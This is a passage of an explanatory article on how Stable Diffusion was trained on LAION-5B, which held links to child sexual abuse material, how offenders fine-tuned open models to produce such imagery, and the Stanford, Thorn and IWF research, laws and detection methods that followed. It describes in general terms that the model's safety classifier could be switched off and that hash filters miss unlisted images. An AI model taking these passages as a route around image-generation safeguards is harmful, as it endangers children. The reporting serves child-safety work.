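# Stability AI and child sexual abuse material in training data and outputs

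## How Stable Diffusion was trained and released, 2022

Stable Diffusion is a family of text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written descriptions. Stability AI, a British company that Emad Mostaque founded in 2019, supplied the computing power for the first versions in 2022 and released the later ones itself. The models' training data came from LAION-5B, a 2022 dataset of more than five billion image links. Stanford researchers later found that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or video showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Offenders have also adapted the models, which anyone can download and change, to produce new abuse imagery. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recounts that the Stanford group had already identified this danger in an earlier study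 with Thorn, a nonprofit that works on child safety online.

### The making of LAION-5B

LAION is a German nonprofit that builds open datasets and models. Christoph Schuhmann, a high-school teacher, founded it in 2021, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026). Large companies were then training image models on collections that outsiders could not inspect, and LAION wanted a public equivalent.

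Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they built the dataset of that name from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They selected images with alt-text, the short description a website attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines, and downloaded them using about 300 rented machines. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and text into comparable lists of numbers, to score how well each description matched its image. Discarding the poor matches removed about nine tenths of the 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion with English descriptions.

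A second program gave every image an NSFW ("not safe for work") score for sexual or otherwise explicit content, most of which is legal, and flagged about 3 percent. LAION kept these images in the dataset and tagged them so that users could decide what to leave out. The team tried to remove illegal content, again using CLIP, but conceded that automatic filters let harmful images through. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford study, said in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that LAION had relied on keywords it chose itself, some of them ill-suited to the task, and that a child-safety organisation could have helped it screen out all the known abuse images during the crawl. The standard technique, hash matching, was available in 2022. It compares an image's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM, so it cannot catch images that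 no one has listed yet.

Each entry in LAION-5B holds a link to an image, a caption, the image's dimensions and a few scores, but not the image itself. To train a model, developers have to download the images from the original websites. LAION offered free software for this, and *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the announcement of the dataset, put the download time for the whole collection at a week on ten machines. Developers who do this end up with copies of whatever the links lead to, including illegal images. This matters for responsibility because LAION distributed an index and the trainers of Stable Diffusion made the copies.

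LAION warned its users. Beaumont called the dataset uncurated and advised against building finished products with it, and Schuhmann and colleagues recommended "academic use-only". Beaumont also thanked Stability AI for computing resources, and Schuhmann and colleagues thanked it for continuous financial support. The company was close to the project and the warnings were public, though sponsorship did not put Stability in charge of the filtering.

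### How the model learns from captioned pictures

Training repeats one short procedure hundreds of thousands of times, each time on 2,048 pictures. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the technical notice from the Munich university group behind the model, describes the procedure. An encoder compresses each picture into a small grid of numbers, an eighth as wide and as high as the original, and a text encoder converts the caption into numbers. The program then adds random noise to the compressed picture and feeds the result, with the caption, to a neural network, which predicts the noise that was added. Finally, the program adjusts the network's internal parameters, called weights, to reduce the squared difference ‖ε − ε̂‖² between the true noise ε and the prediction ε̂.

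To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then enlarges the resulting image.

The model's weights do not store photographs as files, and it runs without its training images. It can sometimes copy them, however. CompVis had not removed duplicates from the data and saw some memorisation of images that recurred. Compositional generalisation, the ability to combine concepts learned from separate images, probably matters more here. It allows a model to draw an astronaut on a horse, for example. A model that has learned from ordinary photographs of children and from adult pornography may be able to combine the two even if its training set contained no abuse images. Thiel made this point about the first Stable Diffusion models, whose data included both. Removing every illegal file from LAION-5B would therefore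 not, on its own, have removed the capability.

CompVis published four successive versions, and its card lists the data for each:

- Version 1.1 began with 237,000 training steps on the English-language portion of LAION-5B, then took another 194,000 on a subset of 170 million high-resolution images.
- Version 1.2 continued from there for 515,000 steps on "improved aesthetics" images, which a program had selected for size, predicted beauty and the probable absence of a watermark.
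- Version 1.3 added 195,000 steps on the same subset.
- Version 1.4 went back to version 1.2 and added 225,000 steps on a later aesthetic selection.

The model card records no filtering by NSFW score. LAION had supplied a tool for excluding explicit images, but the developers instead selected images for aesthetic quality and the absence of watermarks. They had at least a general idea of the consequence, because the card states that LAION-5B "contains adult material" and that the model was "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms".

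### The release of August 2022

Stability AI opened Stable Diffusion to researchers on 10 August 2022, promising in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* that the model would empower "billions of people". It released the model to the public on 22 August with open weights, so anyone could download the learned parameters, then run and change the model on their own computer using only a consumer graphics card. By mid-October, Stability reported more than 200,000 downloads, along with 1.5 million users of its web service, DreamStudio.

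Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards that accompanied the files. The licence permitted commercial use and made users responsible for ethical and legal conduct. A "Safety Classifier", on by default, checked finished images and removed undesirable ones, though the company said users could readily adjust it.

Neither the licence nor the classifier restrains a person who wants to ignore it. The licence has to be enforced, and the licensor can't see what someone generates offline. The classifier is a separate component on the user's machine, so the user can turn it off. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that these measures were not a substantial barrier to misuse. They found no public report from Stability of red teaming, the deliberate testing of a model for harmful outputs, aimed at sexual content. They contrast the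 release with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had launched four months earlier. OpenAI kept that model on its own servers, filtered explicit images from the training data, screened prompts and results, and could suspend accounts. Researchers got past some of these controls, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make sexual images of particular people.

On 8 August 2022 Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, the website that would host the weights, warned Stability staff in a chat that someone might take the open model without its safeguards and generate "horrible things". Passos was worried mainly about the brand, and suggested giving the academic model a different name from Stability's filtered service. The message became public through the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright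 and trade mark case that the picture agency Getty Images brought in London.

Open weights also allow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of images to change what it produces. Users build on the original training and add only the new subject or style. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the result easier to share because it leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the change in a small file that other people can load alongside the base model. Thiel estimated at the end of 2023 that there were probably thousands of models derived from version 1.5 and said that hobbyists had mostly made them better at producing explicit content.

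### Who is responsible for version 1.5

Patrick Esser of Runway, a New York AI company, and Robin Rombach of the CompVis group in Munich led the work on the first versions of Stable Diffusion, and Stability provided the servers. How much of the model was Stability's own became an issue in the Getty case. In June 2022 Mostaque wrote to an investor about "our cutting edge open image model". A year later, Stability AI (2023) told Congress that it had collaborated with research partners on the release. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that the work was a collaboration. CompVis controlled the pages that hosted the files for versions 1.1 to 1.4, and in her view Stability did not publish those files by linking to them from its website.

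That ruling concerns only direct liability for infringing intellectual property, and Getty had not argued that Stability was jointly liable with CompVis. Stability accepted that it had itself offered version 1.4 to the public through DreamStudio. The law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, lists an appeal as pending.

Getty dropped version 1.5 from its claim, and the judge mentions it only in passing, as an "unofficial" release of around October 2022. Better evidence comes from a Hugging Face discussion page from the days of the release, titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*. Runway had posted the weights on Hugging Face under its own account. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, then announced that Stability had asked for their removal, calling them a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach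 and that the model was the work of Esser and Rombach under an open licence, and thanked Stability for "the compute donation to retrain the original model". Stability's lawyers withdrew the request and Hugging Face closed the matter. Some commenters guessed that Stability had been holding the version back until it could restrict explicit output, but nobody in the discussion produced proof.

Runway released version 1.5, and Stability at first tried to stop it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) similarly describes Runway as the model's creator and Stability as its funder. This record supports Stability's statement that it did not choose to publish 1.5. It gives less support to treating the model as unrelated to Stability, because Stability's computers had trained the line of models it came from and the company first reacted by claiming ownership.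 Stability AI's later *Stable Safety* carefully limits its promise of robust training-data filtering to versions "developed exclusively by Stability AI", which excludes the whole 1.x series.

Runway's page stayed up for almost two years, until the company removed it in late August 2024. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. Runway did not mention child safety. The timing suggests that outside pressure may have played a part, because only days earlier David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still publicly accessible. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

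### Version 2.0 and what came after

Version 2.0, released on 24 November 2022, was plainly Stability's own model. Rombach had joined the company by then, the weights appeared on Stability's pages, and the team had trained the network from scratch. The developers again trained on a subset of LAION-5B, but this time they first used LAION's NSFW detector, at a setting they called conservative, to remove explicit images. In the model card, they claimed only that this would "partially mitigate" the presence of adult material.

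Mostaque, the head of the company, gave the reason on its Discord server: "can't have kids & nsfw in an open model" (The Verge Today, *Ai image generator stable diffusion version 2 nsfw artists data changes*, 2022). This meant developers would have to remove one or the other. He was making the argument from compositional generalisation, three months after the release of a model whose training data had contained both.

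Many users were angry. One on Reddit called the removal of explicit content "censorship" and contrary to the spirit of open source. Fortune (2022) reported other complaints: the new model was worse at depicting celebrities and no longer imitated named artists on request. If Mostaque's explanation in The Decoder is right, these losses came from a change of text encoder, not from the removal of explicit content. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's encoder with one that LAION had developed, and the new encoder's training data had far fewer celebrities and artists. Users could fine-tune the model to restore them, Mostaque said, since adding material to a model is much easier than taking it out. The same is true of explicit content, so filtering makes misuse harder but doesn't rule it out. Users who disliked the new model could also keep using 1.5.

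Version 2.1 followed in December 2022 with further training and altered NSFW filter settings, and the filter change is relevant to the later claim that Stability rolled back its safeguards. After that the company disclosed less. The cards for SDXL, a higher-resolution series released in 2023, do not describe how Stability trained the models, and the High Court of Justice observed that they also no longer mentioned adult, violent or sexual material in the data. Stability did accept in the Getty proceedings that all versions of Stable Diffusion had used subsets of LAION-5B. It never published the weights of version 1.6, which it offered from November 2023 only through its own servers. The card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, from 2024, refers to "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data". Taylor and colleagues call this wording vague and tentatively attribute it to scrutiny of LAION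 and AI developers. Thiel could examine the early models' training data because their makers had named it, but a buyer or regulator who wanted to check version 3.5 in the same way would have no list of images to start from.

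## Abuse imagery made with adapted Stable Diffusion models, 2023 to 2026

Child-safety researchers began finding highly realistic AI-generated CSAM in early 2023, a few months after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5. AI-generated CSAM includes any abuse imagery made or altered with a generative model, including pictures that use a real child's likeness.

### The Stanford and Thorn paper of June 2023

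*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) traced the new imagery to advances by the community developing open-source image models. Its members had made AI-generated adult pornography increasingly realistic, and offenders used the same models and techniques to produce CSAM.

*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), a legal paper written with Thiel's help, attributes this progress to fine-tuning on explicit images, which the makers of the first diffusion models had done little to prevent. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) treats the open-source diffusion models of 2021 and 2022 as the turning point, because they let people without technical skill misuse the technology too.

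In June 2023, photorealistic AI-generated images still made up less than 1 percent of the CSAM files shared in a sample of online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse, according to Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024). About 66 percent of the AI-generated images in the sample looked photorealistic.

Thiel and colleagues proposed, among other measures, watermarking generated images and biasing models against sexual depictions of minors. Developers have to build these measures in before they release a model, so neither could affect the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers. In *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, its announcement of the paper, the Stanford Internet Observatory warned that the problem would probably worsen unless many parties intervened.

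By late 2024 Thorn was asking companies to take down models that were trained on CSAM or could produce it, and to remove CSAM from training data. It also advised developers not to train one model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children, because the model can combine the two to produce CSAM, which is known as compositional generalisation.

### One forum in September 2023

The Internet Watch Foundation, which later formed a partnership with Stability AI, is a British nonprofit that finds and assesses CSAM online and seeks its removal. For its 2023 report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, researchers identified all 20,254 AI-generated images that users posted in September 2023 to one forum on the dark web, which people reach through anonymising software. They set aside 9,146 that either showed no children or were clearly legal. Twelve analysts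 assessed the other 11,108 over a combined 87.5 hours, or about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,562 to be criminal pseudo-photographs and 416 to be criminal prohibited images. Together these were 27 percent of the images assessed and about 15 percent of all the AI-generated images posted to the forum that month.

The two categories come from different UK laws. The Protection of Children Act 1978, which Parliament amended in 1994, makes it a crime to take, distribute or possess an "indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph of a child". The image only has to appear to be a photograph, so a prosecutor does not have to prove whether a camera or a computer produced it. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers possession of "a prohibited image of a child", generally a cartoon, drawing or animation. This offence has more conditions and carries a shorter sentence. The analysts found six times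 as many pseudo-photographs as prohibited images, so most of the criminal material was realistic.

The count showed that people on one forum were already posting thousands of realistic illegal images, but it cannot show how many were posted elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledged that this forum's users preferred less explicit imagery and pictures of girls, and that a few regular posters supplied large batches. In its ordinary work, the foundation had confirmed AI-generated CSAM in only 15 of that year's reports by October 2023, whereas in 2022 it had found CSAM on more than 255,000 webpages.

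The evidence about Stable Diffusion in this study is indirect, because the public version hides the software's name in most of the forum comments. The foundation reports an "overwhelming consensus" for one open-source tool, and Stable Diffusion is the only open-source product among the three leading image generators it discusses. It also describes a popular base model whose developers used parts of an open index of image links, and whose training data included pornography in early versions but not in later ones. Only Stable Diffusion fits that description. In one comment that does name it, a user complained that version 2.0 and later versions were trained on much more heavily filtered data, which made sexual imagery of any kind harder to produce. Stability's filtering therefore had some effect on people trying to make abuse imagery, although they could go back to the earlier model.

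In 2024 Thorn called Stable Diffusion 1.5 the most popular base model among offenders. Most of them used versions that others had trained further on adult pornography, and some then added LoRAs trained on CSAM. Thorn gave no percentages for this ranking, but said other organisations had found similar trends. It considered 1.5 a uniquely high risk partly because the training data contained CSAM, as Stanford reported in December 2023, and partly because the data allowed the model to combine concepts it had learned separately.

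Thorn thinks better precautions by the original developers would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who made most of the derivatives had taken the same care. It still considers the developers' precautions essential.

### From still images to video

Internet Watch Foundation analysts first documented fully synthetic abuse videos in the foundation's July 2024 update, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). The videos were jerky and easy to recognise. Still images were more advanced. On a forum the analysts surveyed in 2024, 90 percent of the AI-generated images they assessed were realistic enough to fall under the law on photographs. Thorn's updated analysis showed a similar change, with 82.8 percent of sampled AI-generated images now photorealistic.

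In 2025 the foundation's analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The analysts placed 65 percent of the videos in Category A, the most serious of three legal grades, compared with 43 percent of the criminal videos made without AI. In the 2023 forum study, 22 percent of the realistic images were in Category A, close to the 20 percent the foundation recorded for CSAM across the internet in 2022.

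The 2023 total came from a deliberate search of a single forum and the 2025 total from a year of the hotline's work, so the two can't be compared directly. Without the videos, the total for all of 2025 is 4,586 still images, less than twice the number of realistic images that analysts found on one forum in one month of 2023. This does not mean that production slowed, because the count depends heavily on where analysts look and for how long.

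Analysts' counts also miss a good deal of this imagery. Analysts record an item as AI-generated only when its source or metadata indicates this, so they probably count some convincing fakes as photographs, and will do so more often as the tools improve. They also cannot see what people keep on their own devices or exchange through encrypted networks.

Reports in the United States are also hard to interpret. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) cites figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of CSAM. Reports involving AI-generated material rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. Reports can increase because there is more material, but also because companies search harder or label what they find more carefully. Meanwhile, the share of AI-generated images in the communities that Thorn sampled stayed at around 1 percent.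 The number of these images could still have grown if members were sharing more of everything, but they had evidently not displaced photographs there by late 2024.

The videos are the best evidence that the material itself has grown. Analysts were already recording AI-generated videos in 2024 but found very few, all of poor quality. A year later they described realistic motion as commonplace. More searching might explain part of the increase in number, but not the improvement in quality. The foundation's headline figure, a 26,385 percent rise, is so large mostly because there were so few videos to begin with.

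None of these totals measures current use of Stable Diffusion. The Internet Watch Foundation still calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, because they run on a person's own machine without moderation. Some forums ban members who try to use online services, for fear that the companies could identify them. But the foundation's 2026 report does not break the imagery down by model or name a version of Stable Diffusion offenders now prefer. Version 1.5 was designed for still pictures, and the foundation does not say which models produced the videos. The most recent direct evidence that offenders favoured version 1.5 therefore comes from Thorn, in November 2024.

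Adapted models are still in circulation. In December 2025 analysts found 202 offered in one dark-web forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of identified victims. In 2023 the foundation had found just over 100 posts on a forum in which users claimed to share such models. The two figures do not give a growth rate because the earlier one counts posts rather than models.

### Harm to children and to investigations

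Fine-tuning lets offenders make new pictures of a child whose abuse ended years ago. The Internet Watch Foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser recorded what he did to her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders have trained LoRAs on those images and offered the LoRAs for free. Analysts sometimes recognise a picture as synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. Another survivor, whom the Guardian called Megan, feared that altered images might make her abuse look harmless.

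Other victims have no history of abuse. Offenders take faces from ordinary photographs of child actors and children they know. A study by UNICEF, Interpol and the child-protection network ECPAT covered 11 countries and found that images of at least 1.2 million children had been turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. That figure covers all tools, including apps that "nudify" photographs, so it does not show how many cases involved Stable Diffusion.

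Realistic fakes also interfere with the search for abused children. An unfamiliar abuse image may be the first sign that a child is in danger. Investigators who cannot tell whether it is synthetic may spend time looking for someone who does not exist, or may dismiss a real photograph and miss a child they could have rescued. Pfefferkorn expected online platforms to report both real and synthetic images and leave the authorities to sort them, adding to a system that already had too many reports. The Internet Watch Foundation thought in 2023 that it would seldom refer a nonexistent child to the police, because its analysts refer a child's case only when they have identifying details, such as a name or school, which synthetic images usually lack.

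Synthetic imagery harms real children when the model reproduces them, though some offenders claim it hurts nobody. When the children are invented, the dispute is about the effects of viewing the images. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2021 survey by the Finnish group Protect Children, in which 37 percent of respondents said they had sought contact with a child after viewing CSAM. The survey predates Stable Diffusion and concerned CSAM in general, and it cannot establish that viewing caused the contact. But it does not support the idea that synthetic images are a safe substitute, and the foundation says there is no evidence that they are.

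### The UK offence and authorised testing

In 2023 a person in the UK could legally possess a model fine-tuned on CSAM, although the images it produced would be illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation recognised that lawmakers might find this hard to change, because possession could count as mere preparation for a crime, and a prosecutor would need to prove what was in the model's training data and what its maker intended.

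In February 2025 the government announced that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". When the Internet Watch Foundation published its report in early 2026, the bill had reached the report stage in the House of Lords. The foundation expected it to receive Royal Assent and become law within weeks, though an Act can let ministers decide when particular provisions take effect. The offence is aimed at people who produce or pass on abusive models, and the foundation's description does not extend it to the developer of a general-purpose model that others have adapted.

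The United States had no federal law that explicitly banned such models. Pfefferkorn suggested that Congress prohibit trade in models trained on photographs of real abuse, because existing law did not cover them. A ban on all synthetic abuse imagery would conflict with a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that the Constitution protects wholly virtual images unless they are obscene.

The law can also obstruct safety work, because a developer who tests whether a model can produce CSAM may commit a crime. The UK government therefore moved to let designated bodies, such as the foundation, test AI models. The foundation welcomed the measure and offered to check models independently before and after release. In early 2026 this power, too, still depended on the bill passing. Testing before release could keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, but version 1.5 had already been released.

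### Recognising abusive LoRAs from their weights

Websites that host LoRAs have a similar problem. They usually judge a file by the uploader's description, user complaints and sample pictures. An uploader can lie about a file's purpose, and a moderator who generates pictures to check it may create CSAM.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, published in July 2026, proposes examining the LoRA file itself, without writing prompts, producing pictures or running the model. The researchers computed a compact signature from the strongest changes that a LoRA makes to the base model and found that it revealed the subject of the training images, across different datasets and base models. They also found that the weights contained traces of capabilities that a file's description and ordinary prompting do not reveal.

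*Evaluation without Generation*, which appeared three months earlier, describes a method that does run the model, but without generating an image. The researchers feed in random noise, record the network's internal activity, and use these records to separate harmless LoRAs from those that specialise in explicit material.

A hosting site could use either method to screen files before anyone downloads them, but this would not cover the LoRAs that offenders exchange on private networks.

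## The Stanford study of LAION-5B, December 2023, and the cleaned dataset

Until late 2023, child-safety researchers thought image models produced the new abuse imagery by combining concepts they had learned separately (compositional generalisation), as *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023) recounts. They did not assume that the training data contained any CSAM. In September 2023, David Thiel's team at Stanford began to check whether it did.

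The tip came from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a LAION-5B entry whose caption appeared to describe child exploitation. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), Champandard also noticed that someone had reported a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022. A LAION engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that they had removed it. LAION had known of the risk since at least 2021, when its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, wrote in a public chat that the team had tried to eliminate illegal images but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

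Searching for CSAM is a crime in the United States, even for research, and Thiel told Hendrix that this was why the evidence had remained anecdotal. After Champandard's posts, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist said that people had spent a lot of time looking for CSAM and had found none.

### Searching without viewing the images

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined two kinds of hash matching with a search for related entries and a machine-learning classifier. The first kind used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service based on perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that capture what an image looks like and can survive small changes to the file. The Stanford team started with entries that LAION's own software had rated as probably explicit and sent their web addresses to Microsoft. The service fetched each image and compared it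 with known CSAM, so the team never downloaded the images.

The team passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which runs Canada's hotline for reports of online child exploitation and is legally allowed to view such images. Its staff removed false matches and noted when they could not judge a person's age.

Researchers then used confirmed images to find others on related subjects. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that in one segment of the dataset, 27 matches led to 2,773 further candidates. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA recognised 88 of them as known CSAM. The 88 comprised 43 different images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

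For images that were not on any list, the team used a classifier from Thorn, which estimates how likely a picture is to be CSAM, and sent the highest-scoring results to the Canadian centre. The team also compared a list of exact fingerprints from NCMEC with those already stored in LAION's metadata. An exact fingerprint no longer matches if the file changes at all, but this comparison worked even if the link to an image was dead.

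### What the published numbers count

The team examined more than 32 million entries, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). That is just over 0.5 percent of LAION-5B. They identified 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

Much of the confusion in the press came from outlets choosing between these two figures. O'Brien and Hadero reported more than 3,200 suspected images, while Bloomberg Law's *Large AI Dataset Has Over 1,000 Child Abuse Images, Report Says* (2023) led with the confirmed total. David's *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) gave a third number, at least 1,679 illegal images. This may be a subtotal from some of the detection methods, or come from an early version of the report, which Stanford revised several times in the week after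 publication. The best documented minimum is 1,008. The other 2,218 suspected instances have been neither confirmed nor ruled out.

The suspected instances make up 0.000055 percent of the 5.85 billion entries, or about one in 1.8 million. The confirmed ones make up 0.000017 percent, or one in 5.8 million. The rate among the entries examined was much higher, about one in 10,000, but the team had chosen those entries as the most likely to contain CSAM, so that rate can't be extrapolated to the whole dataset.

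Thiel called the total a significant undercount. About 30 percent of the links the team checked were already dead, but the images might still have been online when developers downloaded the data in 2022. If CSAM had disappeared at the same rate as the other images, the true number would be 1.43 times what the team could see (1/0.7). CSAM probably disappears faster, since hosts have more reason to remove it. The lists of known CSAM are also incomplete, and LAION's ratings of explicit content, which guided the search, are imperfect. Thiel told Hendrix that the true figure was perhaps 30 to 50 percent higher, then offered a "gut feeling" of two to five times what the team had found.

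Many of the images were on ordinary social media and adult video sites. Thiel explained that platforms usually scan pictures when users upload them, so they can miss those uploaded before scanning began or before anyone added them to a list of known abuse images. He suggested that platforms also scan the pictures they already hold.

### The recommendations and LAION's reply

Thiel had begun the project hoping to find the illegal links and delete them from the dataset. But LAION-5B had a public change history, so an update that removed only those links would have given readers a list of them. Stanford therefore recommended that most people holding training sets derived from LAION-5B delete the sets or work with an intermediary to clean them.

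The Stanford Internet Observatory's report said that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures "should be deprecated and distribution ceased where feasible", as quoted by Courthouse News. It advised against training any model on both erotic material and pictures of children, and recommended restricting web-scale datasets to research. It also said that developers of future datasets should check their images against lists of known CSAM.

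LAION (2023) replied on 19 December, the day before Stanford published. It said that its datasets contained only links and that it had applied "rigorous filters" before release, and announced that it was temporarily taking the datasets down. The Hamburg data protection commissioner had meanwhile discussed the matter with LAION, which acknowledged that European privacy law required immediate deletion of the CSAM data.

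LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not contacted LAION beforehand. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn the responsible organisation first so that it can act before the news spreads. With earlier notice, LAION could have removed the links sooner, but this would not have changed the models already trained.

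### Re-LAION-5B, August 2024

LAION had hoped to bring the data back in the second half of January 2024, but did not release the new version, Re-LAION-5B, until 30 August. It worked on this version with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian centre and Stanford. The first two supplied more than 16 million fingerprints of known or suspected CSAM. LAION compared these, and a separate list from Thiel, with fingerprints it had computed for the dataset in early 2023 to protect against tampering, so its staff did not have to open any of the links (LAION, 2024).

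Stanford's list produced 1,714 matches, the Canadian centre's 1,129 and the Internet Watch Foundation's 18. The lists overlapped, and LAION removed 2,236 links in all, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported as confirmed. To avoid revealing which links led to CSAM, it also removed about 65 million other entries that its software rated as explicit and whose text matched child-protection keywords. People with old copies can now delete everything missing from the new version without learning which links those were. A second, stricter edition leaves out about 176 million entries, including most of the explicit material.

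LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper bound and says it refutes claims of "many thousands" of links. The figure is an upper bound only for material that LAION could match to its partners' lists, which omit images that nobody has reported. Exact fingerprints also miss copies that someone has resized or saved again. Thiel supplied 3,114 fingerprints, so at least 1,400 of them matched nothing in LAION's records. Still, the result is evidence against the higher guesses. At 2.2 times Stanford's confirmed total, it is near the bottom of Thiel's range if he was counting from the confirmed images.

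LAION also removed links to children's personal photographs that Human Rights Watch had reported. The photographs were not CSAM, but Human Rights Watch (2024) warned that training on pictures of real children helps models make convincing deepfakes of other children. It had found photographs of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children in the dataset. LAION said it could confirm private information in only some of the reported links but had removed every match as a precaution. It still advises against using the dataset to build commercial products.

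The cleaned dataset can help people who train new models, but it does not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already learned from the old data. A developer who wanted to remove that influence with confidence would have to retrain the model from scratch on clean data. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models built on improperly obtained data, in five cases by the end of 2023, according to 404 Media. But such an order cannot remove copies from private computers. "We can't take that back," Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre told O'Brien and Hadero about the older model. When Re-LAION-5B appeared, Thiel praised the improvements and told ABC News that the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

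### Stability's "filtered subset"

In December 2023, Stability AI responded to the study by saying that Runway had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability told The Register that it had disagreed with the decision to release it. It also said that the study covered LAION-5B as a whole, whereas "Stability AI models were trained on a filtered subset of that dataset". It said it had later fine-tuned its models "to mitigate residual behaviors" and that it filtered prompts and images on its own service. The Register asked whether Stability had known about CSAM in LAION-5B and whether any had entered its models. A spokesperson declined to answer the first question and did not say whether the subset contained CSAM.

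"Filtered subset" accurately describes the training data for the 1.x models, but the filters were not meant to exclude explicit content. CompVis selected images by language, resolution and visual appeal, and Thiel told Hendrix that the first models had been trained on the material LAION rated as unsafe.

LAION's 2024 figures divide the matches by language. The English portion contained 788 of the 1,714 matches from Stanford's list and 459 of the 1,129 from the Canadian centre's. The subset on which Stable Diffusion 1.1 began its training, the English portion, therefore included links to suspected CSAM.

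The model was not necessarily trained on all those images. Its first stage ran for 237,000 steps of 2,048 images each, or about 485 million images, which is 21 percent of the 2.3 billion in the English portion. If CompVis drew them at random without repeats, and every link still worked, this stage would have included about 165 of the 788 matches. This estimate is rough, and some of the matches may not have been CSAM. But something would have had to filter out the matches for none to be included, and the published training record describes no such filter. Versions 1.2 to 1.4 all built on version 1.1. The same estimate cannot be made for the later training stages, because LAION gives no separate count for the aesthetic selections.

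Stability's answer fits version 2.0 much better. Its developers removed images that LAION's detector rated as explicit, and most of the CSAM Thiel found had very high ratings. This is partly because he had searched among highly rated images, but LAION saw the same pattern when it compared the partners' lists with the whole dataset. The filter would probably have removed most of the known CSAM. Stability said in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) that it had made the filter less restrictive for version 2.1. This may not have let the CSAM back in, since so much of it had very high ratings, but Stability has given no count that would show whether it did.

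### How much the abuse images contributed

The Stanford Internet Observatory announced that the models "are trained directly on CSAM". In its report, it wrote more cautiously that the amount of CSAM probably had some influence, though not necessarily a drastic one, beyond the model's ability to combine "the concepts of sexual activity and children".

The first models' ability to generate CSAM probably came mostly from compositional generalisation, which is combining concepts learned separately, because their training data contained far fewer abuse images (a few thousand) than explicit images and ordinary pictures of children. No one in this debate has trained two models that differ only in whether their data included the CSAM, so the size of its direct contribution is unknown. That experiment would be hard to run lawfully.

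The main reason not to dismiss the direct contribution is that some images are repeated. A model trained on the same picture several times is more likely to produce something close to it, as CompVis acknowledges in its notice for version 1.3 on Hugging Face. Thiel found known abuse images up to eight times in a single segment of the data. The danger is more that the model will reproduce images of a particular victim than that it will learn a general concept. Neither Stanford's announcement nor the press accounts describe an unmodified Stable Diffusion model doing this, so it remains a plausible risk.

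The people in the pictures have concerns beyond what a model can generate. Dan Sexton of the Internet Watch Foundation told 404 Media that victims would not have expected a machine to learn from their abuse, and that it matters to them that their images are excluded from any dataset.

### Filtering out children

Thorn advises against training a model on both adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children. One way to follow this advice is to remove the pictures of children from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives.

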